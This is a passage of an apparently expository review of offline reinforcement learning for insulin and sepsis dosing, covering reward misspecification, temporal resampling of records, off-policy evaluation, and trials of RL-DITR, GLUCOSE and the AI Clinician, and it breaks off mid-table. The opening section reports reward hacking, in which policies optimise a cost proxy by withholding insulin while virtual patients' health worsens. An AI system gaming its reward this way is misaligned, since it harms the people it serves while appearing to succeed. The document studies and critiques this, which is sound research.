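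*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy does well on the *proxy reward* that its designers wrote down but badly on the true goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) included insulin dosing among their test problems. They trained policies to minimise a medical risk score, which served as the proxy, and then judged them by cost to a patient who struggles to pay for insulin. Larger neural networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $0.32 a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit.

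Later studies swapped the two, making the cost of insulin and hospital visits the proxy and low health risk the true goal. This is the version that harms patients, though an insurer might think cost a reasonable score because sick patients are expensive. If the bill covers only insulin and emergency visits for low glucose, as Pan's did, giving less insulin reduces both items. Avoiding one visit saves as much as 4,200 units of insulin cost, about three months' supply for the average user in the Diabeloop records. Meanwhile, glucose can stay at 300 mg/dL for weeks without adding to the bill.

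In the glucose experiment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), cost and health risk were correlated under an ordinary policy, so the proxy looked sensible. Optimising the proxy broke that correlation and made the patient's true outcome worse than under the ordinary policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that optimising the proxy on the same task reduces cost but not overall health risk. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses this task. All of this work uses virtual patients.

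Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that staying near the ordinary policy limits the damage. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and let r be their correlation under the ordinary policy. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's mix of states and doses departs from the old mix. The true gain is then at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the patient is sure to gain at least 0.5. If the policy has to move further for the same proxy gain, so that χ² = 4, the bound drops to −0.25, so the patient may be worse off.

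This distance covers the states that a policy reaches as well as the doses it gives, whereas the cloning term in TD3+BC compares only doses. A small extra dose at every step adds little to that term, but over a night the extra insulin can move glucose into a range that the records hardly cover.

Offline algorithms were designed to cope with a lack of data, and Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether they can also prevent reward hacking. The PAINT experiments offer a little evidence that they might. When Emerson, James and colleagues reversed 80 per cent of the patients' simulated labels, the controller still performed well, and it deteriorated badly only when every label was wrong. They attribute this to the caution of offline learning and to goals close to those of the recorded controller. A score based on cost would be a harder test, because it would favour doses that differ from the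 recorded ones.

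## A simulated trial of insulin policies trained on regrouped records

Hospital records are less regular than an insulin pump's, because a nurse may check a patient's glucose twice in twenty minutes when something looks wrong and then not again for hours. Most researchers convert such records to a regular timetable before training a policy, which is called temporal resampling or *binning*. They divide each hospital stay into equal intervals, average the measurements in each interval and treat the interval as a single decision.

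Researchers regroup records into regular intervals mainly for convenience. The usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that decisions come at fixed intervals. Staff also record the doses they change but rarely record a decision to leave a dose alone. Regrouping lets researchers count each interval without a change as such a decision.

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies for their preprint, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), and found that 43 used regrouped data. The intervals ranged from ten minutes to six months, and four hours was the most common, mainly in sepsis research. Of the other seven studies, three had regular data to begin with, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and only one, on the blood thinner warfarin, modelled the irregular timing.

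### A glucose spike that appears to follow the dose

An invented morning in intensive care shows what regrouping can do. The patient starts on 2 units of insulin an hour.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:40 | Glucose 140 mg/dL |
| 09:30 | Glucose 150 |
| 10:20 | Glucose 260 |
| 10:30 | Nurse raises the drip to 5 units an hour |
| 11:30 | Glucose 220 |
| 12:30 | Glucose 170 |
| 13:00 | Nurse lowers the drip to 2 units an hour |
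| 13:30 | Glucose 150 |

A researcher now groups the morning into two-hour intervals, which gives two rows of training data. The action in each row is the time-weighted average insulin rate for that interval, and the state is the average glucose from the previous interval. The researcher uses the previous interval because the average for 10:00 to 12:00 includes the 11:30 reading, which the higher dose had already affected. A policy that used that average would have information from after its own decision.

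| Decision time | Glucose before | Insulin given | Glucose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 145 | 4.25 units an hour | 240 |
| 12:00 | 240 | 3.5 units an hour | 160 |

In the first row, the nurse more than doubles the insulin of a patient whose glucose is normal, and glucose rises sharply. In the second, the insulin rate and glucose both fall. An algorithm trained on only these two rows would learn that insulin raises glucose.

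### Insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They looked for readings that seemed to have prompted a response within four hours. In 39,342 cases, an increase in insulin followed a reading above 180 mg/dL, typically after 14 minutes. In 2,049 cases, a decrease or a stop followed a reading below 70 mg/dL, typically after 8 minutes.

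They then grouped the records into intervals of one, two, three and four hours. Whenever a reading and its response fall into the same interval, the response appears to come first. This happened to more than 70 per cent of the pairs, and the share rose with the length of the interval. (The paper's abstract can be read as counting only the pairs within one interval, but the methods count all of them.)

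The figure is plausible. If the boundaries between intervals fall at random, a response 14 minutes after a reading has a 77 per cent chance of being in the same one-hour interval as the reading and a 94 per cent chance of being in the same four-hour interval. The faster nurses respond to a reading, the more often the regrouped record places their response before it.

Averaging also hid many dangerous readings, because readings of 55 and 165, for example, average to a healthy 110. It also merged separate dose changes into a single change that nobody had made.

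### The trial on virtual patients

Distorted records do not necessarily produce a harmful policy, so the team used the UVA/Padova simulator to test for harm. They used 18 of its 30 virtual patients for training, six for deciding when to stop training and six for the final test, with equal numbers of children, adolescents and adults in each group.

The simulator runs in ten-minute steps. The team changed it so that each insulin rate lasts for a random time, drawn uniformly between ten minutes and two hours. The policy's inputs are the patient's glucose, the current insulin rate, the time of day and any carbohydrates since the last observation. An episode lasts 48 hours but ends early if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL.

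A program played the part of the clinician. It had learned by trial and error on the simulator, and the team deliberately chose a version that scored 70 to 80 per cent of its best result, to leave the new policies some room for improvement. It generated ten million steps of data, which the team prepared in four ways:

| Version | What counts as a decision |
|---|---|
| Raw | Each real decision, with its true duration |
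| 10-minute | Every step, so a rate held for an hour becomes six decisions |
| 2-hour | One average insulin rate per interval |
| 4-hour | One average insulin rate per interval, merging 3.7 real decisions on average |

On each version they trained three algorithms. Behavioural cloning simply imitates the recorded doses, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) marks down unfamiliar ones. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never needs the value of an unrecorded dose during training. It replaces the maximum over all possible doses with a function V, which it fits to the Q-values of the recorded doses using unequal weights:

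$$\min_V\;\mathbb E\Big[w\,\big(Q(s,a_{\mathrm{rec}})-V(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a_{\mathrm{rec}})>V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Frost and colleagues set τ to 0.9, so a dose with a Q-value above V counts nine times as much as one below it. If the records contain two equally common doses in some state, with Q-values of 2 and 10, V is 9.2, compared with an average of 6. V therefore approximates the value of the best doses that clinicians gave. The algorithm fits Q to the reward plus the discounted V of the next state. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded doses, weighting each in proportion to $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, so the policy copies good doses more closely than bad ones.

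The team repeated each combination of algorithm and data version 50 times and ran every finished policy for 30 episodes on each test patient. Trained on raw data, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the program that had generated the records. Results worsened as the records were grouped into longer intervals, from 10 minutes to 2 hours to 4 hours. Every policy trained on 4-hour data scored below the program it had learned from, and up to 60 per cent below policies trained on the raw data. Among the policies trained on regrouped data, only those using IQL on the 10-minute records outperformed the original program, and only modestly. The pattern was similar in a simple navigation game in which a program has to reach a goal without falling into lava.

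The 60 per cent is on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best observed policy scores 1, so it can't be converted into hours of good glucose control. The reward also penalises low glucose only lightly. Under the formula, a ten-minute step at about 112 mg/dL earns 51 points and a step at 50 mg/dL loses only about 10, so one ideal reading cancels out five severe lows. Ending an episode early carries a penalty of 10,000 points.

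On the clinical measures, which are easier to interpret, only policies trained on raw data consistently both increased time in range and reduced the share of episodes that ended early. With behavioural cloning on the 2-hour and 4-hour data, nearly all episodes ended early, at one of the two glucose extremes. The invented morning suggests one way this could happen, since a program that imitates the first row gives 4.25 units an hour to a patient at 145 mg/dL.

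The 10-minute version contains no averages, so its weakness must have another cause. Policies trained on it learned to choose doses that could be corrected ten minutes later. A rate of 6 units an hour delivers 1 unit in ten minutes, but 12 units if it is held for two hours. However, these policies also did worse than expected when the team let them decide every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate, because a policy that makes twelve decisions in two hours has twelve chances to drift into states that the records do not cover, instead of one.

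### Why fitted Q-evaluation missed the problem

The team also estimated each policy's return by fitted Q-evaluation and compared the estimate with the policy's actual return on the simulator, a comparison that hospital records do not allow. On the raw and 10-minute data, the estimates for IQL and CQL were fairly accurate. On the 2-hour and 4-hour data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for policies that actually matched the baseline or fell below it. The abstract gives this range as a multiple of the policies' actual returns, which understates the error for any policy that fell below the baseline.

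The estimates were wrong because the evaluation used the same distorted rows as the training. The second row of the invented morning shows glucose falling from 240 to 160 after a cut in insulin. A policy trained on many such rows will reduce insulin when glucose is high, and a Q-function fitted to them will predict that this lowers glucose and earns a high return. Both fit the regrouped records, but in those records patients respond to insulin as no real patient does. Starting the estimates from patients outside the training group, as Frost and colleagues did, cannot correct this.

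More data would not necessarily help either. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) study a single decision where the analyst has only a condensed version of the patient's history. They prove that the condensed records are guaranteed to determine a policy's value only if, for each action, all histories condensed into the same record have the same importance ratio, π(a|s)/π_b(a|s).

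Suppose two kinds of patient both have an average glucose of 140, but one kind is steady and the other swings between 60 and 220. Nurses give a high dose to 20 per cent of the steady patients and 80 per cent of the swinging ones, while a new policy that knows only the average gives it to half of each group. The ratios for the high dose are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the condition fails. By the paper's worst-case formula, the policy's success rate could remain uncertain by up to 37.5 percentage points even with unlimited data. This is the same hidden confounding as with the untouched meal trays, except that the hospital recorded the difference and the analyst averaged it away. The theorem covers merged histories but not events in the wrong order.

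### Keeping the natural intervals

Frost and colleagues recommend leaving the decision times as they are and using a *semi-Markov decision process*, a framework in which the time between decisions can vary. Let Δt_k be the number of time steps from decision k to the next one, and let p be the reward at each step. Training then fits

$$Q(s_k,a_k)\approx r_k+\gamma^{\Delta t_k}\,V(s_{k+1}),\qquad r_k=\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t_k-1}\gamma^{i}\,p_{t_k+i+1}.$$

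The sum includes every reward received while a dose is in force, so it penalizes a dose that causes low glucose in its second hour. The factor γ^Δt discounts future rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions. With γ = 0.99 per ten-minute step, the factor is 0.99 if the next decision comes after ten minutes and about 0.89 if it comes after two hours. A standard Markov decision process would use 0.99 for both. The policy has no information about how long its next dose will last, so it learns to choose doses that work well on average over the possible waits.

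The framework is decades old, and existing offline algorithms need little change to use it. In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) converted three of them, including batch-constrained Q-learning. Only the converted versions learned the best policy in test environments with variable timing, and the team report similar results on warfarin dosing records.

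Without regrouping, researchers still have the practical problem of working out when clinicians decided to do nothing. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) solve this for intensive-care insulin by counting every glucose reading as a decision, since a clinician would be likely to ask for advice then. They label each decision as maintaining, stopping or changing the drip, based on how the rate changed, if at all, over about the next half hour. Applied to MIMIC-IV, the method gives 376,310 decisions at their original times for 12,209 patients.

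Frost and Harris trained IQL and CQL on these decisions, each with a fixed discount and with a semi-Markov one. All four policies had higher estimated returns than the clinicians, and semi-Markov IQL had the highest. But they evaluated the policies only with fitted Q-evaluation, so nobody knows whether the ranking would hold at the bedside. They acknowledge the risks of hidden confounding and extrapolation. Frost and Harris were also two of the three researchers behind the simulated trial, so their paper is a follow-up and not an independent replication.

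### How far the simulated result applies

Frost and colleagues concede that their simulator may exaggerate the damage. A policy with four inputs loses a great deal when two of them are averages, whereas a hospital record has dozens of other measurements that might reveal the spike. The team also chose decision times at random, regardless of the patient's condition, so that the uncertainty would not depend on the length of the regrouped intervals. In a real ward the timing is informative, because staff check more often on patients they are worried about. Regrouping would discard that information too, so the simulator could instead understate the damage.

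The trial also mixes several possible causes of poor performance. Policies trained on 4-hour data had to make decisions every ten minutes to two hours, so some of their loss in performance may come from this mismatch rather than from reversed or averaged records. The 10-minute results show that wrong assumptions about timing do harm even without averaging, but the experiment does not measure how much harm reversal adds. The reported confidence intervals reflect variation between training runs, and six test patients are too few to show how the results vary between patients.

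The accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation on the raw data is probably a best case. The program that generated the records had the same information as the policies that learned from them, so there was no hidden confounding. The dataset also had ten million steps, far more than most hospitals can provide. A hospital study that kept the natural timing of its records could still have hidden confounding or too little data.

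*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) provides some evidence from another research group and another disease. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real patient records. The ranking changed with the details of training, but policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall in one set-up. This is consistent with the simulated trial, in which longer intervals did more damage. It is weaker evidence than the trial because Sun and Tang had to estimate performance from regrouped records, and such estimates were badly wrong in the simulated trial.

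## Insulin dosing tested with hospital patients and clinicians

Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only one developed an insulin policy from old records and then tested it on patients. That study, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), introduced RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients. In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, and many patients eventually need injections. Hospital staff give these injections only a few times a day, so a doctor has time to check each dose, which is impossible with a pump that changes its rate every few minutes.

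RL-DITR also learned from records regrouped into seven daily slots: before and after each of the three meals, and at bedtime. These slots follow the ward's routine of glucose checks and injections, so they probably mix up the order of events less than the four-hour intervals used in sepsis research, although the team did not test this.

### A policy that practises on a model of the patient

The team had records of 119,941 days of treatment for 12,981 patients at two Shanghai hospitals. They first trained a *patient model*, a neural network that predicts how a patient will respond to a dose. One part condenses the patient's history into a list of numbers, called the state. A second part uses that state and a proposed dose to predict the next state and the reward. A third converts each state into a glucose reading and the chance that the reading is in the target range. The model simulates the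 next day in seven steps, feeding each predicted state back into the second part.

The policy then learned from the records and the simulated days together. Training minimised

$$L=-\sum_t R_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_t\hat R_t\log\pi(\hat a_t\mid s_t)+L_{\mathrm{imitation}}.$$

The first term makes a recorded dose more likely if a high return followed it. The second does the same for the policy's own doses, using the returns the patient model predicts. The third penalises any difference from the dose the clinician gave. To recommend doses, the system builds up plans of seven doses, keeps the ten most promising at each step and chooses the plan with the highest predicted return.

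Training on a model lets the policy try doses that are absent from the records, but what it learns is only as reliable as the model's predictions. The model's day-ahead glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL in the internal test data and 41 mg/dL in the external data. The target range is only 110 mg/dL wide, and a patient with a predicted reading of 100 mg/dL could easily be at 62. The imitation term limits the effect of these errors by keeping the policy near doses that doctors have used.

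The reward also fails to distinguish mild from severe low blood sugar. It is a clipped version of the Magni risk score, highest at about 112 mg/dL, close to zero at 180, and −1 for every reading below 70 or above about 219. A reading of 35, which is an emergency, therefore receives the same penalty as a reading of 69, which a snack may correct.

### From old cases to the ward

Wang's team moved towards patients in four stages.

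| Stage | Cases | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases from a training hospital | 40 patients, 226 doses | Three specialists | Average error of 1.18 units for RL-DITR, 1.46 for junior, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior doctors |
| Old cases from another hospital | 40 cases | Three specialists | They preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating doctor's in 64.2 per cent of comparisons, and in 65.8 per cent when they repeated the review |
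| Live recommendations | 20 patients, 40 plans | Endocrinologists at the bedside | They adopted 77.5 per cent at the second review |
| Trial | 16 patients | Glucose readings | Mean glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L |

In the first two stages, the specialists did not know which plans came from RL-DITR. This removes prejudice for or against a machine, but in the first stage the same specialists also supplied the doses that counted as correct. They worked at Zhongshan Hospital, whose records had helped to train RL-DITR, so its doses may have matched theirs partly because it had learned the local prescribing habits.

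In the third stage, the endocrinologists reviewed the plans twice, at least two weeks apart, and adopted more of them the second time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but the adoption rate does not show whether the endocrinologists had seen good evidence that the system was reliable or had just become used to it. The difference matters in the trial because the main protection against a bad dose was a doctor's willingness to reject it.

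### The trial in 16 patients

The trial ran at Zhongshan Hospital from June to October 2022. It enrolled adults aged 18 to 75 with an HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose over the past few months) between 7 and 11 per cent. It excluded pregnant women, patients awaiting surgery and those with acute complications such as ketoacidosis. Doctors chose each patient's first insulin regimen. RL-DITR then recommended changes for up to five days, and twice a day the doctor in charge reviewed its recommendations and decided whether to adopt them. All 16 patients received this care, so there was no control group.

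The main outcome, the mean of seven finger-prick glucose readings a day, fell from 11.1 mmol/L (about 200 mg/dL) in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L (about 155 mg/dL) in the last 24 (p < 0.01). Time in range, measured by wearable glucose sensors, rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent, or about 19 minutes a day.

This is encouraging, but several things besides the policy could have lowered glucose. The hospital served standard meals at fixed times. Long-acting insulin can take a few days to reach its full effect. People also tend to enter hospital when their glucose is unusually high, and some would have improved anyway.

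To decide how many patients the trial needed, the team assumed that mean glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and that clinicians adjusting insulin in the usual way would reduce it by 2.5 mmol/L. The observed fall was also 2.5 mmol/L, so the trial cannot show that any of it was due to RL-DITR. RL-DITR may still have saved the doctors time, or done better than they would have done alone with these particular patients.

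### What zero severe lows can establish

No patient had a severe low, which the trial defined as a finger-prick reading below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help. A reading of 45 mg/dL would not count, and neither would a brief overnight low that a patient slept through, because the last routine finger-prick was at bedtime. The sensors would record such a low, but the team had switched off the alarms and did not use the sensor data to guide treatment.

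Even with a perfect count, 16 patients are too few to show that severe lows are rare. Suppose each patient has the same probability p of a severe low during the trial. The chance that none of the 16 has one is (1 − p)¹⁶. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{16}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 0.17.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of severe lows as high as about 17 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, a trial of this size would have a 44 per cent chance of recording none. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would require 299 patients with no severe lows. The calculation assumes that patients are independent and equally at risk, and it applies only to similar patients over a few days of treatment.

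It also applies only to RL-DITR under supervision. Doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations and rejected about one in ten. If each twice-daily review counted as one recommendation, there were at most 160 recommendations and about 16 rejections, or one per patient. The published results do not describe the rejected doses. The rejections may have reflected harmless differences of opinion, or a few may have prevented severe hypoglycaemia.

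Wang and colleagues suggest that the system could be especially useful to junior doctors and to doctors outside endocrinology. However, the trial took place on a specialist endocrinology ward, and less experienced doctors are less likely to recognise a bad dose, so the safety result may not apply to them.

### GLUCOSE, for the first day after heart surgery

A second system has been tested much more extensively on patient records but has not treated anyone. Heart surgery puts the body under stress that raises glucose, even in people without diabetes. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, which recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day. The researchers trained it on 5,228 patients from MIMIC-IV, then tested it on another 920 from the same database and 649 from eICU,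 a database that covers 208 American hospitals.

GLUCOSE combines conservative Q-learning with distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the range of possible returns from a dose instead of only the average. Two doses may have the same average return even if one occasionally causes dangerously low blood sugar, and a distributional method can tell them apart. This improves safety only if the policy chooses the dose with the milder worst case, and the paper does not describe a rule for doing this.

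The designers set a hard limit of 10 units an hour, which few clinicians exceeded in the training data. A patient who needs more has to get it from a doctor. The designers also subtracted a small penalty from the reward that grows with the square of the dose. The rest of the reward has the same weakness as RL-DITR's, since it gives an equal penalty of −1 for every reading below 70 or above 220 mg/dL.

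Desman and colleagues estimated GLUCOSE's returns by fitted Q-evaluation and compared them with the returns that clinicians had achieved.

| | 920 test patients | 649 external patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, from the records | −1.29 | −1.02 |
| GLUCOSE, estimated | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| Estimated gain | 1.29 | 0.39 |

The gain is less than a third as large in the external hospitals. Differences between the patients may explain some of this, but so may the way the team chose the policy. They trained 200 versions and kept the one that scored best on the 920 test patients. A version chosen this way usually owes part of its score to luck, so its score on those patients is too high, and the external figure is the better estimate of the gain.

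GLUCOSE's figure is still a prediction, while the clinicians' figure comes from what happened, so the comparison favours GLUCOSE if the evaluation model is too optimistic. The team also regrouped the records into one-hour intervals, which can place a glucose reading after the dose it prompted. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) reports a more modest result for insulin in a broader group of intensive-care patients, with policies that performed about as well as clinicians according to an ensemble of off-policy estimates.

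The external group is small because Desman's team had to leave out 4,838 patients whose records did not show exactly how much of a drug they received, or when. The team also ran GLUCOSE on most of these patients and found that it recommended similar doses, so the policy behaves consistently in the wider group. But nobody can estimate whether those recommendations were good without exact records of the doses patients received.

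### Agreement with specialists

The most striking claim for GLUCOSE is that its doses were closer to the ideal than the bedside clinicians' doses. To set the ideal, two senior endocrinologists reviewed the first day of 20 patients, ten from each database, and each wrote down the dose they would have given every hour. They could see the entire day, including the insulin the patient received and what happened to glucose afterwards. The ideal was the average of their two doses.

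| Average distance from the reference, units an hour | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Clinicians who treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensivists | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensivists | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |

The last three groups also had hindsight, while GLUCOSE and the treating clinicians did not. Coming close to the senior intensivists was therefore a good result for GLUCOSE. However, none of its differences from those three groups was statistically significant.

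On the eICU patients, GLUCOSE beat the treating clinicians by 0.34 units (p = 0.003) and the nurse practitioners by 0.38 units (p = 0.38). The paper does not explain why the slightly larger difference had a much higher p-value. The first test may have counted every hour as a separate observation. Hourly doses for the same patient are closely related, so 24 hourly records from each of ten patients are not 240 independent observations.

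A more basic problem is that the reference dose is an opinion. No patient received the endocrinologists' doses, so nobody knows what glucose levels they would have produced. If one endocrinologist would give nothing and the other 4 units, the reference is 2 units, a dose that neither recommended. The measure also counts doses that are too high and too low as equally wrong. For a patient at 80 mg/dL with a reference dose of 1 unit, giving none and giving 2 units are scored as equal errors, but only the 2 units are likely to cause hypoglycemia.

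The largest disagreements between GLUCOSE and the treating clinicians occurred at glucose levels of around 140 mg/dL, where clinicians in the MIMIC-IV test group gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Desman and colleagues regard the lower doses as more cautious and closer to the guidelines. They may be right, but a clinician may also have known something missing from GLUCOSE's inputs, which include no information about food. For example, a feed may have been about to start.

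Finally, two other senior intensivists rated all the dosing plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability without knowing who had written them. GLUCOSE's plans scored at least as well as the senior intensivists' plans in both databases. Such a review is good at catching absurd doses, and any system ought to pass one before it reaches a ward, but it measures only whether experts expect a plan to be safe.

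Both teams also use real glucose readings to support their programs. In both sets of records, patients did best when the dose they received was close to the one the program would have chosen. But this may be due to differences between the patients rather than the quality of the program's advice, as it was for the sepsis policy of never treating anyone. A clinician and the program will probably agree on the routine dose for a patient whose glucose is steady, and such patients tend to do well anyway.

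Desman and colleagues propose running GLUCOSE silently alongside normal care before testing it in a prospective trial.

### Other trials in people

The other two human trials in Frost's review are Gao and colleagues' test of brain stimulation (2023) and Fan and colleagues' pilot study of a digital therapy for incontinence (2026). The supplementary table listing them does not record how many people took part, what harms occurred or how often anyone overrode the policy. A mistake by either system would also have quite different consequences from an insulin overdose, so the trials provide little evidence about the safety of dosing drugs.

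The RL-DITR trial did not randomly assign patients to the system or to doctors, but a trial of a related program, iNCDSS, did. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which included 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and compared the program with senior doctors. After five days, time in range was 76.4 per cent with the program and 73.6 per cent with the doctors, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 systematic review. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points.

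The trial was designed to show that the program was not much worse than the doctors, within a margin that Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives as 6 points. The lower end of the interval is well within that margin, but the interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that the program was better. Adverse events did not differ significantly between the groups. AJMC (2025), a trade publication, notes that all the hospitals were in China and that five days is too short to show much about long-term control.

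Zhen Ying also co-wrote the RL-DITR paper, and the two systems do the same job. But iNCDSS is described as "AI-based" and "machine learning-driven", terms that cover many methods besides reinforcement learning, so the trial is not clear evidence for a learned policy like RL-DITR's. It does show that a randomised comparison with senior doctors is feasible on an ordinary diabetes ward. Detecting rare harms would need a larger trial. If about 75 of the patients used the program and none had severely low blood sugar, the true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

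## Sepsis treatment policies judged from past records

A doctor can see within hours whether an insulin dose worked, but the main outcome in sepsis is whether the patient is alive weeks later, after a dozen or more treatment decisions. None of the three prospective trials in Frost's review concerned sepsis, so the evidence for learned sepsis policies comes almost entirely from past records. Researchers have argued about that evidence since 2018, and many of their objections apply to any treatment that doctors reserve for sicker patients.

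### The AI Clinician

Sepsis lowers blood pressure, which can starve the organs of oxygen. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow them. Both treatments can do harm. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that up to two-thirds of sepsis patients end up with too much fluid, which can flood the lungs, and studies that link high doses of vasopressors to heart complications and higher mortality. Decades of research have not settled how much fluid a particular patient needs or when to start a vasopressor.

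In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, most of them at Imperial College London, published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. Many later studies reused its data and design.

| Part of the problem | The AI Clinician's version |
|---|---|
| Records | Intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after |
| Time step | Four hours, so at most 18 decisions |
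| State | One of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements |
| Action | One of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels |
| Reward | A single score at the end, based on survival to 90 days |
| Evaluation | Weighted importance sampling, with resampling to estimate the uncertainty |

The team counted how often patients in each group moved to each of the other groups, died or went home after each combination of doses. From these counts, the algorithm found the combination with the highest expected return for each group, leaving out doses that doctors rarely gave.

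The paper's main claim was that this policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. On average, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given. In a second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

### Jeter's objections and the replies

Jeter and colleagues posted a critique of the AI Clinician online in February 2019. A month later, its developers answered point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They stressed that the program was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to advise on patients.

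The most serious objection was that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of Jeter's repeated runs. Komorowski's team explained this as Gottesman's team had explained a similar result: only the healthiest patients had gone without drugs, so the score was based on them alone. They argued that the same bias did not favour the AI Clinician, because a policy produced by that bias would mostly recommend no treatment, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

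I find that reply incomplete because it addresses only what the policy recommends, while the objection is also about how the policy was scored. The score depends on the patients who received the recommended doses, and they can be healthier than average even if the policy treats more aggressively overall. Gottesman and colleagues had already found that patients whose treatment matched a learned sepsis policy had unusually short stays. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, helped write that earlier paper.

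The reply also offered evidence that the recommended doses were familiar to doctors. In 513 of the 750 patient groups, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5 per cent of the time, but in the other 237 they had not. Patients went through about 14 decisions on average, so even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time at every step, only about one patient in 16,000 would receive the recommended doses throughout.

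Jeter's team wanted a reward based on blood pressure, which responds quickly to treatment. The developers argued more convincingly for a reward based on survival, citing trials in which different blood-pressure targets made no difference to mortality and others in which improving a short-term measurement led to worse survival. But a survival reward provides less statistical information, because each patient has only one outcome for the whole series of decisions. Gottesman and colleagues give this as one reason why importance sampling is unreliable for sepsis, and contrast sepsis with glucose control, where every reading can produce a reward.

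The developers' complaint about the reproduction was also fair. Jeter's team built its model from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. This excludes the decision of whether to start a drug, which is often the hardest one.

The critique also showed a patient whose mean blood pressure stayed at about 50 mmHg, below the usual target of 65, for more than ten hours while the doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues objected that a single case proves nothing and that external factors probably explained the doctors' behaviour. They added that their own dataset could contain similar patients. They may well be right about the external factors, but unrecorded reasons for withholding treatment are a typical source of hidden confounding.

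A policy may also overuse a treatment because it has few others to choose from. Gottesman's team trained a policy that could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared once the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors. Apparently it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and had only one way to provide it. The AI Clinician controls only two of the many treatments that a sepsis patient receives, so it could overuse them for the same reason.

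Later work found that these design choices can determine the result. *Position* (2024), which calls for a critical reassessment of learned treatment policies, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Performance varied widely with the evaluation method and how researchers set up the decision problem, and in some cases choosing treatments at random scored higher than the learned policies. The problem persisted in 2026, when a single patient carried almost all the statistical weight in one sepsis evaluation.

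That 2026 study, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used both a doubly robust estimator and fitted Q-evaluation. It trained three evaluation models for each policy and averaged their predictions. These models were separate from the one that had helped choose the treatments, which avoids one source of inflated scores. But in one analysis, both estimators used the same probabilities for the new policy's actions, so any agreement between them is even weaker evidence than usual.

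### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose one of the AI Clinician's patient groups contains 200 people, half of them in septic shock. The vasopressor lowers the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent for patients in shock. Of the others, 10 per cent die with or without it. Doctors can tell who is in shock, and they give the drug to 80 of those patients and only 10 of the others.

| | In shock | Not in shock | Both together |
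|---|---|---|---|
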